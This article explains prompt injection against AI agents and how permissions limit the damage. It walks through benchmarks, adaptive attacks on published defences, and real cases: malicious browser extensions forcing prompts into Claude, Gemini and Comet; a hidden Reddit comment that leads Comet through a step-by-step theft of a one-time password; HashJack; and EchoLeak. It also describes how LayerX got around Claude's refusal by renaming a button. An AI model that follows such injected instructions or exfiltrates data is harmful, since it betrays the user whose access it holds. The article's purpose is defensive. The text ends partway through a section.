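# Defences against prompt injection through tool, plugin and extension permissions

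## How prompt injection works and what permissions have to do with it

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads, and the model follows them instead of its user's. The name dates from 2022, and companies have since connected models to mailboxes, browsers and file stores, so an injection can now cause bad actions as well as bad answers. An agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling outside functions, often over many steps. These functions, such as reading a file, opening a page or sending an email, are called tools.

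The harm a prompt injection can do depends largely on permissions, the rules that software outside the model enforces to limit what an agent, or a program running beside it, may do. A model that can only summarise will at worst produce a false summary, but if it can also send email, it can email a company's files to a stranger.

### Direct and indirect injection

In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to break the rules its developer set. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker's instructions are in something the model reads while it works, such as a web page, an email or the output of a tool.

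Greshake, Endres and colleagues first described the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They noticed that an application that fetches outside text blurs the line between data and instructions. An attacker therefore doesn't need access to the victim's machine and can instead leave text where a model is likely to pick it up, such as on a public page that a search brings up, in an email that an assistant processes, in a snippet that a user copies from a website into a chat, or even in an image. Microsoft Edge's chat sidebar, which could read the open page, followed instructions on the page that were invisible to the user. Greshake and colleagues also warned that a model that both reads and sends email could spread an injection from inbox to inbox like a computer worm.

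These routes all involve untrusted content, meaning any text or data that someone other than the user or the system's operator could have written. Most of the input to an agent that browses or reads mail is untrusted.

### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection looks like an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's data to the database separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command.

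David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025 that such a fix can't be applied to language models. A model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's web page as one sequence of tokens (words and word fragments), and predicts the next token. In his example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling the system to approve it.

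Developers put markers around the different parts of a model's input and train the model to give the user's part more weight. But the markers are tokens too, and training only strengthens a tendency, which nothing outside the model enforces. David C describes such methods as imposing a distinction on a technology that does not have one, and he thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever remove prompt injection the way parameterised queries removed SQL injection.

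### Whose code, and whose authority

People mix up tools, plugins and extensions, which differ in who runs the code and whose authority the code uses.

A browser extension is third-party code that a user installs in a browser. It runs on the user's machine and can read or change web pages within the permissions granted to it. On a site where the user has logged in, it works inside the user's session. An extension that can change a page can sometimes also write to an AI assistant on that page.

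A plugin or connector links an AI assistant to an outside service, such as a calendar or customer database, and gives the assistant tools for using it. Its code often runs on the supplier's servers, and it typically accesses the user's account with a key that the user or their employer approved. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that lets programs called MCP servers offer tools to an agent.

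A tool is a single function that the model can call. The model doesn't run the function itself. It writes the tool's name and the details of the call, and the surrounding software carries out the call with the user's or operator's authority. So code written by one party runs with another party's authority. With an agent, whoever wrote the text that led the model to choose that call is also a concern.

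### The confused deputy and least privilege

Computer scientists had a name for this situation long before language models. Norm Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) on a shared computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, which held both its usage statistics and the billing records. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user did not have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the records. The compiler was a "confused deputy" because it acted for two parties and had no way to distinguish whose authority it was using at a given moment.

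David C recommends treating prompt injection as a confused deputy problem. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for instance by having the compiler open the user's file with the user's own rights, but he calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". The designer should therefore assume that an injection can do whatever an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools could do, and should choose the agent's tools on that basis.

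That advice applies the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. The principle is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. This limits the damage a component can do when it goes wrong, but doesn't stop it from going wrong. Whoever controls an agent's input can use the agent's permissions, so an attacker can do less with an agent whose permissions are narrow. David C also passes on a rule of thumb from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should drop to that party's privileges. This rule is awkward to enforce when one agent has to read a stranger's page and then write to somebody on the user's behalf.

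### An office assistant and a supplier's web page

An office assistant might be able to read its user's mail, open web pages, read a shared folder and send mail. A buyer asks it to compare a supplier's web page with the quote in her inbox and reply to the supplier. The page contains an instruction, hidden from human visitors, to mail the contracts folder to an outside address. If the model follows it, the assistant reads the folder and sends the message. Sending private data to a place the attacker can read is called exfiltration.

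The model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The software around the model ran both calls because they used tools the agent was allowed to use, and the mail server accepted the message because it came with the buyer's credentials. No password leaked, and no component malfunctioned in the usual sense. Only the first step depended on the model's judgement, and the other two would have happened the same way for any text the model treated as an instruction.

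The permissions are plainly too wide for the task, which requires only one email, one page and one reply to a known address, not the contracts folder. Removing access to the folder would still leave an inbox that may hold a rival supplier's quote, and the tool for sending mail can't be removed because the task needs it. Even a correct reply goes to the company whose page carried the injection.

Developers have produced cases much like this one in testing. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attack that an automated attacker found against the Atlas browser's agent. The attacker planted an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation.

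### How researchers keep score

Nearly every evaluation measures attack success rate and utility. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completes with a given defence in place. Both measures are needed because an agent that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero but also zero utility. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) reports that PromptGuard, a filter that discards any document it flags, blocked most of one attack on a small model, but the agent finished only 16.19% of the users' tasks.

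Researchers report scores for many defences on AgentDojo, a test bed that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *AgentDojo* (2024). It simulates four settings: an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank. The first version had 74 tools and 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each setting also has attackers' goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address, and places where the attacker's text can sit, such as the body of an email. Pairing every user task with every goal in the same setting gives 629 security cases. The workspace, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 cases. The later *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the number of pairings above 900.

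Ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox or bank account afterwards to determine whether the task or the attack succeeded. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. They measure utility both without an attack and under attack. Under attack, a case counts only if the agent completes the user's task without causing adversarial side effects.

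The models of 2024 solved fewer than 66% of the tasks even when they were not under attack, and attacks on the best performers succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. Adding a separate detector reduced the attack success rate to 8%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, but one of the paper's warnings still applies. It is very easy to build a defence that stops any particular attack, so a defence deserves credit only after somebody has tested it with attacks designed to defeat it.

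### Filters and training under a determined attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks. The researchers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, typically measured against a fixed list of known attacks or a generic automated search. In an adaptive attack, the attacker proposes a text, observes how the defended system responds, revises the text and tries again. The researchers ran this loop with gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning, a genetic search in which a language model suggested the mutations, and human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. Some of the 12 defences target jailbreaks, in which users try to extract forbidden answers, and the rest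 target prompt injection.

The results were bad across the board:

- Prompting defences add wording that reminds the model of the user's task or marks off the untrusted part. Two of them, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, held AgentDojo's stock attacks to as little as 1%. The adaptive search got above 95% against both.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions and had reported 2% on AgentDojo. The search reached 96%.
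- Filters put a separate classifier in front of the model. Three of the four fell to more than 90% of attacks, and the most resistant, PIGuard, to 71%.
- MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search reached 76% without knowing how the defence worked and 95% once it did.

The group compared the automated search with the human participants on a subset of cases. The automated search succeeded 69% of the time, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded 100% of the time.

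The filters missed many of the successful texts because those texts contained nothing that looked like an attack. They presented the harmful action as a routine step that the user's own task required. On the supplier's page, a line about paperwork that buyers must send would read like ordinary business prose, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block many legitimate pages.

The test was arguably generous to the attacker. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set no tight limit on computing power, and they gave the search the filters' confidence scores, which someone planting text on a web page would not normally see. They also caution against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. The attacker's advantages give some reason to doubt the exact percentages, but less reason to trust the defences, since an attacker can often subscribe to the same assistant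 and practise on it, and the human participants succeeded with limited feedback. All 12 defences work on the model or the text, and none restricts what the tools may do.

Training has improved since then, though training on more attacks does not necessarily make a model more robust. Researchers at Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, whose work Help Net Security reported in November 2026, retrained a small model on attacks from each of two generators. The generator that found more working attacks (7,132 against 4,282) produced the weaker model. New attacks hijacked that model in up to 47.5% of 40 hard tasks, against 27.5% for the other. The same pattern appeared in three of their four setups, probably because the larger set of attacks consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. The group's own method rewards variety of technique and trains the agent to check each action against the user's request.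 With this method, AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but attackers who rewrote their text over around 250 tries still hijacked the agent in up to 10% of the hard tasks.

In late 2025, the NCSC's David C told readers to beware of any product that claims to stop prompt injection. Two weeks later, OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams and social engineering and thought it was unlikely ever to be fully solved. OpenAI still expected its own cycle of automated attacks and retraining to keep lowering the risk.

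### What the newest models score

The risk has fallen a lot. Developers now publish injection results in system cards, the safety documents that accompany a new model, and many use tests from the security firm Gray Swan. The firm collects attacks partly through public competitions. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) described one of these competitions in a paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American government AI institutes.

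Attacks have succeeded less often against newer Claude models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported that, on a Gray Swan test, strong attacks got through to that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), quoted in Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), gives 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% within 15 attempts for the company's September 2026 flagship. Gray Swan has also started a public tracker, and its first results appear in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

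| Model | Attack success rate within 15 attempts | Where published |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | Anthropic's card, in Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | Anthropic's card, in Schneier on Security |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% or 27.0% | Anthropic's card; OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64.7% | Gray Swan's tracker, in Fakti.bg |
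| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 94.3% | Gray Swan's tracker, in iAfrica |

Small differences in the table may not mean much, because two companies ran tests from the same firm on nominally the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and got results seven points apart. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to explain that way, and it matters to anyone who runs an openly downloadable model such as Nemotron as an agent.

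Resistance to prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the model. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the same model operated a graphical screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards. Safeguards can also matter a great deal. For the browser agent on Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reports a success rate per attempt of 31.5% without them and 0.5% with them.

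Two of the best recent results need careful reading. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on zero successful attacks across 129 browser scenarios. By the usual rule of thumb (three divided by the number of trials), that result is still compatible with a true success rate of about 2.3%, and new kinds of attack could raise the rate. OpenAI reports that Astra withstood 99.79% of indirect attacks in its internal test, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks came from GPT-Red, the automated attacker that OpenAI introduced in *GPT-Red* (July 2026), and OpenAI used the same approach to train Astra. The 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is probably a better guide to what an outsider can do, though it allows 15 tries, while the internal figure is an average over single tries.

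Attackers can easily repeat an injection, so the success rate over many attempts matters. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, at least one of k attempts would succeed with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.5, with p at 4.7%, that predicts 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after a hundred. The measured rates are lower, at 33.6% and 63%, which suggests that some scenarios are vulnerable while others withstand repeated attacks. An attacker can also reach many agents, each with its own user and task, through a single supplier's web page. At Opus 5's 0.2% success rate, an injection on a page opened by 5,000 such assistants would succeed against about ten of them. That assumes test rates carry over to ordinary use, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* rightly notes that OpenAI's percentages do not measure the probability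 of a breach in production. Any of those ten assistants could send the contracts folder to a stranger only if its permissions let it open the folder and write to people it doesn't know.

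## How a browser extension can give orders to an AI assistant

In the supplier case, the buyer's assistant followed an instruction hidden on a web page. A malicious extension in her browser could instead ask the assistant for the contracts folder directly and make the request look like hers. Whether this works depends on what the browser allows extensions to do and how the assistant's software determines who is giving it instructions.

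### What a browser lets an extension do

Chrome, Edge, Opera Neon and Perplexity's Comet are all built on Chromium, Google's open-source browser code, and largely share its permission system. An extension's developer lists the permissions it needs in a file called the manifest, and the browser warns the user about the more sensitive ones. Google tells developers that permissions help limit the damage if malware compromises an extension.

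Extensions change web pages through content scripts, which are code that the browser runs inside a page. A content script and the page's code share one live copy of the page, so the script can read what is in a text box or type into it. By default the two run in separate JavaScript environments, which Google's *Content scripts* calls isolated worlds, and neither can access the other's variables. But a developer can run the script in the page's environment instead. Software that identifies a caller only by its web address then can't distinguish the extension's code from the page's.

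The manifest can name the sites where a content script should always run. It can also request host permissions, which give the extension wider access to a site. With them, the extension can add scripts on demand and, with further permissions, read the site's cookies or redirect its traffic. Google lists install warnings for host permissions, such as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit". A content script named in the manifest needs no separate host permission, though the list of sites it runs on can also trigger a warning. Security firms often say an extension has "no permissions" when it has only this kind of content script.

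Ad blockers also need to stop pages from fetching advertisements. The declarativeNetRequest permission lets an extension give the browser a list of rules to apply to network requests. According to Google's *browser.declarativeNetRequest*, this protects privacy because the extension doesn't need to see the content of the traffic. Besides blocking requests, the rules can redirect them to another address or change headers, the settings that travel with a page and can limit which scripts it runs. Redirects and header changes also require host permissions for the site. The install warning for declarativeNetRequest itself, in Google's permissions list, reads "Block content on any page", which doesn't mention redirects or header changes.

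According to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, the browser ranks extensions above web pages, so an extension is allowed to change a page. An extension is not allowed to command other extensions or take control of the browser's own privileged parts.

A browser's same-origin policy normally stops one site's pages from reading another's, but a user may want an AI agent to combine information from several sites. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), of the University of Washington, point out that the agent may then need to read across sites as the browser does. They add that browser makers have had decades to harden their core software, while security for agents is at an early stage. An extension that can command the agent gains the agent's access without asking the user for it.

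### Writing into the chatbot's input box

The simplest route is the box where the user types. The box is part of the page, so a content script can fill it in, submit the text and read the answer. Eshed publicised this route for LayerX, a browser security firm, in *ChatGPT, GenAI Tools Open to ‘Man in the Prompt’ Browser Attack* (July 2025).

LayerX's *A New Vector for Prompt Injection Attacks* describes two demonstrations. In one, an extension received a question from a remote server, opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked the question, sent the answer to an outside log and deleted the chat from the user's history. In the other, the extension queried the Gemini side panel in Google Workspace, Google's office suite, and could do so even after the user had closed it. Akamai, which has since acquired LayerX, republished the post by Aviad Gispan, with a table that lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot,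 Claude and DeepSeek as vulnerable.

The Gemini side panel can search the user's email, contacts and documents, along with every file that colleagues have shared with them. An extension with access to a single Workspace page could use the panel to search files that the user has never opened in the browser. The extension could also ask the panel for a list of customers or a summary of calls, so an attacker would not have to copy and sort the files.

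LayerX says its extension needed no special permissions. That is true of the named permissions in its manifest, but the extension still needed to run a script on the chatbot's page, and Google's documentation counts the list of sites where content scripts run as a category of permission. So a user might well see a warning that the extension can read and change data on the chatbot's site. Many would probably accept it, since legitimate products need the same access. LayerX names three extensions in Chrome's store, Prompt Archer, Prompt Manager and PromptFolder, that are advertised as tools for reading, storing and writing prompts.

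LayerX disclosed the Gemini case to Google, but its post doesn't mention a fix. It isn't obvious what Google would fix, because browsers allow extensions to alter web pages, including a chatbot's. LayerX also reports that 99% of business users have at least one extension installed and 53% have more than ten. These are the company's own figures, and they cover extensions of any kind. Far fewer people will have a malicious extension that can run on their chatbot's site.

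### When the assistant trusts a web address

An attacker gains more by controlling an assistant that can click and type on other sites than by controlling a chatbot in a tab. Anthropic's Claude in Chrome is itself an extension. It puts the Claude model in a side panel, where it can open pages, read them and act on them with the user's logins. Chrome lets an extension list the websites that may send it messages, and the Claude extension accepted messages from Anthropic's own site. One type of message, which Anthropic had built for a demonstration shown to new users, could carry any prompt. The extension passed the prompt to Claude as if the user had typed it.

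Koi, a company that sells extension security, found that outside websites could use this channel and named the attack ShadowPrompt. The Claude extension accepted messages from every subdomain of claude.ai. One subdomain still hosted an old version of a CAPTCHA (a test that visitors are human) supplied by Arkose Labs. That version accepted data from any website without checking the sender, and a flaw in how it displayed the data let the sender run code on the subdomain. That code could then send messages that the extension would accept.

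The ShadowPrompt attacker needed no browser permissions or extension of their own. The victim only had to have Claude's extension installed and visit a malicious page. Koi says the extension had more than 3 million users. It demonstrated that an attacker could steal a token that gives lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Google Drive and contacts. It says an attacker could also have exported the victim's chat history or sent email in their name.

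Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026 Anthropic released a version that accepts messages only from the exact address claude.ai. Arkose Labs repaired the CAPTCHA on 19 February, which also protected people still running the old extension.

The January fix dealt with websites, which can't normally run code on claude.ai. But another extension can, if its manifest declares a content script for claude.ai that runs in the page's own environment. In April 2026 LayerX used this method to send prompts through the same message type that Koi had used. Because the messages came from claude.ai, the Claude extension couldn't detect that another extension's code had sent them. SecurityWeek's *Vulnerability in Claude Extension for Chrome Exposes AI Agent to Takeover* gives the flaw's nickname, ClaudeBleed.

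LayerX's extension again had only a content script on one site, claude.ai. It used Claude to take source code from a private GitHub repository, send email and share a Google Drive file with an outsider. In another test, it had Claude summarise the user's last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message. The browser's rules would have stopped the extension from reaching Gmail, Drive or GitHub directly.

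Claude blocked some of the actions, and consistently declined to share Drive files that belonged to an organisation. LayerX got around this by changing the page Claude was viewing, removing words such as "private" and renaming the "Share" button "Request feedback". The extension then prompted Claude to click the renamed button. It also forged the user's approval for sensitive actions.

LayerX reported the issue to Anthropic on 27 April. Anthropic replied within a day that somebody else had already reported it and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that accepted the messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, kept that part but added a request for approval in the side panel, where another extension can't press the button. This helped users in the default mode, in which Claude asks before acting, but the attack still worked in the mode in which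 Claude acts without asking. LayerX also reports that an extension could open a separate session that behaved like this mode even when the user had chosen the default.

LayerX wants Anthropic to require signed messages, accept messages only from named extensions and tie each approval to one specific action. Signing may help less than it seems to, because code that runs inside a page can usually use any secret the page holds. Removing the message type, as Anthropic first said it would, seems more dependable. Anthropic could also restrict the messages to a fixed set of demonstration tasks, so that nobody could use them to send their own prompts.

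### When an extension alters the page that commands the browser

Some browsers now have a built-in assistant, such as Gemini Live in Chrome, with powers that no extension can request. The Gemini Live panel displays an ordinary web page, the Gemini app at gemini.google.com, but Chrome gives the page special abilities when it loads there, such as reading local files, taking screenshots and using the camera and microphone.

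Unit 42 found that an extension could use network rules to get its own code into the Gemini app inside the panel. Doing this to the Gemini app in a normal tab is easy, and the browser allows it by design, because the page there has no special abilities. In the panel, the extension's code gained all the abilities Chrome had reserved for Gemini. The extension had the declarativeNetRequest permission and could change web pages, much like an ad blocker. In Unit 42's tests, the user only had to open Gemini for the extension to turn on the camera and microphone without consent, read files and folders on the computer, take screenshots of sites open in other tabs and show a phishing page in the panel.

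Unit 42 reported the flaw (CVE-2026-0628) to Google on 23 October 2025, and Google fixed it in early January 2026. When Unit 42 published its account in March, The Hacker News (2026) quoted the researcher Gal Weizman on the risk of putting a new component in such a privileged place.

Weizman later applied the idea to other products while at a company called Forever Security. In September 2026 the company published BragJack, a set of attacks on five products, made up of the Chrome flaw and four new ones. According to The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, each product's model runs on the vendor's servers, and a privileged component in the browser carries out its commands. That component accepts commands only from a trusted web page. An extension isn't allowed to control the component, but it can change web pages, so Weizman's extension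 changed the trusted page and sent commands from there. It needed the same two common permissions as in the Chrome case.

| Product | What the extension gained | Severity score and fix | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, screenshots, browser profile | 8.8 out of 10; fixed January 2026 | $7,000 |
| Perplexity Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | No catalogue entry | $7,000 |
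| Microsoft Edge | Control of the agent | 4.2 out of 10; fixed July 2026 | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | No catalogue entry | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | No catalogue entry | $600 |

Each product trusted a page that an extension could reach. Comet's agent accepted commands from several Perplexity addresses, including a test site with weaker protection than the main site. Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome* describes how the extension blocked the test site's redirect to the main site and ran its own code on the test site. The extension then had Comet read the last five emails in a test account, summarise them and send the summary to another address.

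Edge's assistant has separate modes for thinking and acting. According to a threat bulletin from the consultancy Ankura (2026), the extension exploited a timing flaw in the switch between them, so that its prompt ran as an action. Claude in Chrome accepted prompts from a trusted marketing page. This resembles the trust in an address that Koi and LayerX had already found, but Ankura's summary is too brief to show whether it is the same weakness.

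Severity scores and bounties are a poor guide to the harm here. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* attributes the gap in payments to vendors valuing access to files and cameras more than control of an agent connected to an account. That may explain the payments, but the buyer's contracts are in a shared folder and her quotes are in her inbox. An attacker controlling an agent that can open both and send mail could harm her firm as much as one who steals a file.

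Outsiders can check some of the findings more easily than others. Google and Microsoft fixed their flaws, and both flaws have catalogue entries, which is good evidence that they were real. The findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no entries and rest on Forever Security's own account, though the vendors paid for them. Ankura says the vendors have patched the flaws.

### Why training the model does not stop prompt forcing

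Weizman calls his technique prompt forcing. The extension sends the agent a complete request through the channel that normally carries the user's requests, and can then send more. The attacker doesn't have to hide an instruction in a page and hope that the model obeys it. Ankura points out that because the attack arrives through the user's channel, the model's safeguards never treat it as untrusted content.

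The falling attack rates of recent models are limited evidence about extensions, because a prompt forced by an extension arrives as the user's request. Astra's 99.79%, for example, is a score against indirect injection. Training a model to favour the user's words over a stranger's, if anything, helps the attacker here.

Defences built around the model also miss an attack that an extension adds to the user's request. MELON's second run omits that request, so it would also omit the attack and detect nothing suspicious. Lowering the model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text fails too, because the software attributes the attacker's text to the user.

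Training a model to refuse harmful actions, whoever asks for them, may still help a little. Claude refused to share an organisation's files until LayerX altered the page. But attackers mostly want an office assistant to do ordinary work, such as opening a folder or sending an attachment. A model that refused to do this work for an attacker would also have to refuse it for the buyer.

### Whether this is still prompt injection

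Man-in-the-prompt, ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and prompt forcing all meet the broad definition of prompt injection, but they don't fit either of the usual kinds, direct and indirect, very well. They aren't direct injection because the user is the victim, and they are a poor match for indirect injection because the instructions arrive as the task itself.

A forced prompt also has a different cause. The mistake happens before the model receives the prompt, when ordinary software, the confused deputy in this case, accepts a message without establishing who sent it. The model then correctly treats the message as an instruction and follows it, rather than mistaking data for an instruction. Web developers have dealt with similar mistakes for years, such as when a malicious site gets a visitor's browser to send a request to the visitor's bank under their login.

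LayerX's trick with the renamed button is closer to classic injection, since text that an attacker had put on the page led Claude to misjudge an action. CVE-2026-0628 falls outside the definition. It is a browser flaw that existed because Google had given an AI panel so much power. The extension's code used Chrome's special abilities directly, without needing to influence a model, and according to Forever Security's own list, it did not control the AI agent.

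The distinction matters when deciding what to repair. David C doubts that the problem in the model can be fixed completely, but Anthropic closed the website route to Claude in about three weeks by checking for an exact address. Vendors can fix this kind of error one product at a time, though they can also repeat it, as Anthropic did with ClaudeBleed.

### How much a malicious extension gains

Nobody has reported a real attack of the BragJack kind. The Hacker News describes the findings as researcher demonstrations, and each requires the attacker's extension to be running in the victim's browser already. Man-in-the-prompt and ClaudeBleed also require this, but ShadowPrompt does not. An attacker might get a malicious extension through a store's review, or buy or hijack a legitimate one that people already use, which Unit 42 says it has seen happen.

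Several of the companies that found these flaws have a commercial interest in the subject. LayerX and Koi sell products that monitor extensions, and Unit 42's article recommends Palo Alto Networks' own Prisma Browser as protection against such attacks. This is a reason to discount their more sweeping statements, such as Koi's claim that an attacker "completely controls your browser". There is less reason to doubt the flaws themselves, since Google fixed the one Unit 42 found and Anthropic acknowledged the other two, which were in its own extension.

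A malicious extension can do harm without an AI agent. If it has permission to read and change every site, it can already copy the buyer's email from an open tab and press the send button. For an extension with that much access, controlling Edge's or Opera Neon's agent mostly saves the attacker effort, because they can write one request in plain language instead of code for each site.

The objection is much weaker when the extension's own permissions are narrow. LayerX's extension could run only on claude.ai, yet it reached Gmail, Drive and GitHub through Claude. The extension in Chrome and Comet read files on the computer, though its permission to change web pages doesn't allow that. A user who had checked either extension's permissions would have badly underestimated what it could do.

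Narrower permissions for the agent would limit some of this damage. If the buyer's assistant can't open the contracts folder, a forced prompt can't make it do so, whoever appears to have sent it. Narrower permissions would not have helped against CVE-2026-0628, because the panel itself could read files, and only Google could close the route to it.

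## How instructions arrive through approved tools and ordinary web pages

An attacker can reach the buyer's assistant without a malicious extension. The assistant reads outsiders' text all day, much of it through software that her employer has approved. An instruction can sit on a page the assistant opens, in the results a tool returns, or in the description the model uses to learn what a tool does. Researchers have used each of these routes against real products.

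### A comment on somebody else's website

Parker (2025), writing for Chrome's security team in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, calls indirect prompt injection the main new threat to browsers with built-in agents. He lists malicious sites, third-party content embedded in a page, and user reviews among the sources of injected instructions. An attacker can therefore often plant instructions on a site they don't own.

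Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security* (August 2025), showed how far a single comment could reach. They work for Brave, which makes a browser with its own AI assistant, and they tested a competitor, Perplexity's Comet. When a user asked Comet to summarise a page, the browser gave part of the page to the model without separating it from the user's request. Their demonstration went as follows:

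1. The attacker posts a comment on Reddit and puts instructions behind a spoiler tag, which hides text until a reader clicks on it.
2. The user opens the Reddit post and presses Comet's button for summarising the page.
3. The agent reads the hidden comment, follows it, opens the user's Perplexity account page and copies the email address.
4. The agent starts a new login to Perplexity with that address, and Perplexity emails the user a one-time password.
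5. The agent opens Gmail, where the user is already logged in, and reads the password.
6. The agent posts the address and the password as a reply to the attacker's comment.

The attacker could then take over the user's Perplexity account. The user did nothing after pressing the button.

Each website worked normally. Reddit displayed a comment, Perplexity sent a password to the registered address, and Gmail showed mail to a logged-in user. The same-origin policy stops code on a Reddit page from reading Gmail, but it did not prevent this attack because the agent opened Gmail itself, with the user's login. The data left through Reddit, which the user had chosen to visit, so a rule against contacting unfamiliar addresses would not have caught it.

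Brave reported the problem on 25 July 2025, and Perplexity made a first fix within two days, but it was incomplete. By 13 August the problem seemed to be gone. After publishing on 20 August, Brave tested again and found that Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Other browsers have a similar weakness. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, a 2026 study of seven of them, found that their makers set very different limits on which pages an agent may read and act on. The researchers carried out a complete attack on ChatGPT Atlas, and their university, the University of Washington, reports that four of the seven browsers give attackers ways around the same-origin policy. The attacker still needs a successful injection first, so the finding concerns what an injection can reach, not how often one works. Trail of Bits also attributes attacks of this kind to inadequate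 isolation in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026).

### A link to an honest site

Sometimes the page contains nothing harmful. A web address can end with a # sign and a fragment, which normally marks the part of the page that the browser should jump to. The browser doesn't send the fragment to the website, but some AI browsers gave it to their assistants with the rest of the address. Simonovich (2025), in *Cato CTRL Threat Research*, showed that an attacker could put instructions in the fragment of a link to a legitimate site, and named the technique HashJack.

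The instructions don't appear in the site's server logs or in the requests to the site that security products inspect. The user sees a real bank's page at the bank's real address. Cato, a network security company, says that an attacker can turn any legitimate website into a weapon this way. The attack doesn't require a flaw in the website, but the attacker still has to get the user to open a particular link and then ask the assistant something.

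Simonovich tried six scenarios on three assistants, and the worst outcome depended on what each assistant could do. On a mock banking site, Comet sent details such as the account number and transaction history to the attacker's server in the background. Copilot in Edge and Gemini in Chrome also followed injected instructions, but they could not send data out by themselves. They gave the user false text, such as a bogus support number or a changed medicine dose. Edge also asked for confirmation before opening a link, and Chrome often turned links into Google searches. The same prompts did not work on Claude in Chrome or Atlas.

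The vendors disagreed about whether this was a flaw. Microsoft confirmed it and reported a fix in October 2025. The service that handles Perplexity's bug reports first closed the case because it saw no security impact, but Perplexity later treated it as critical and finished its fix on 18 November. Google rated the severity low, called the behaviour intended and declined to fix it, and the issue was still open when Simonovich published on 25 November. Google's position is easier to defend for an assistant that only writes text, but by December Parker was describing protections for a Gemini that could also act in the browser.

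### An email that a search tool retrieves

The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot did not require anyone to open the attacker's email, whereas the Comet and HashJack attacks relied on the user opening a page.

Copilot answers an employee's question by searching the employee's mail, files and Teams chats and giving the model whatever looks relevant. An attacker's instructions can arrive in those search results. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* how his team at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, exploited this. An outsider sent an employee an email that touched on many common office topics. When the employee later asked Copilot about one of them, the search returned the email along with internal documents. The model followed the email's instructions and put sensitive information from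 those documents into the web address of an image. The employee's browser then tried to load the image, which sent the information out.

Microsoft had defences at each stage, and each relied on an assumption that the attack broke:

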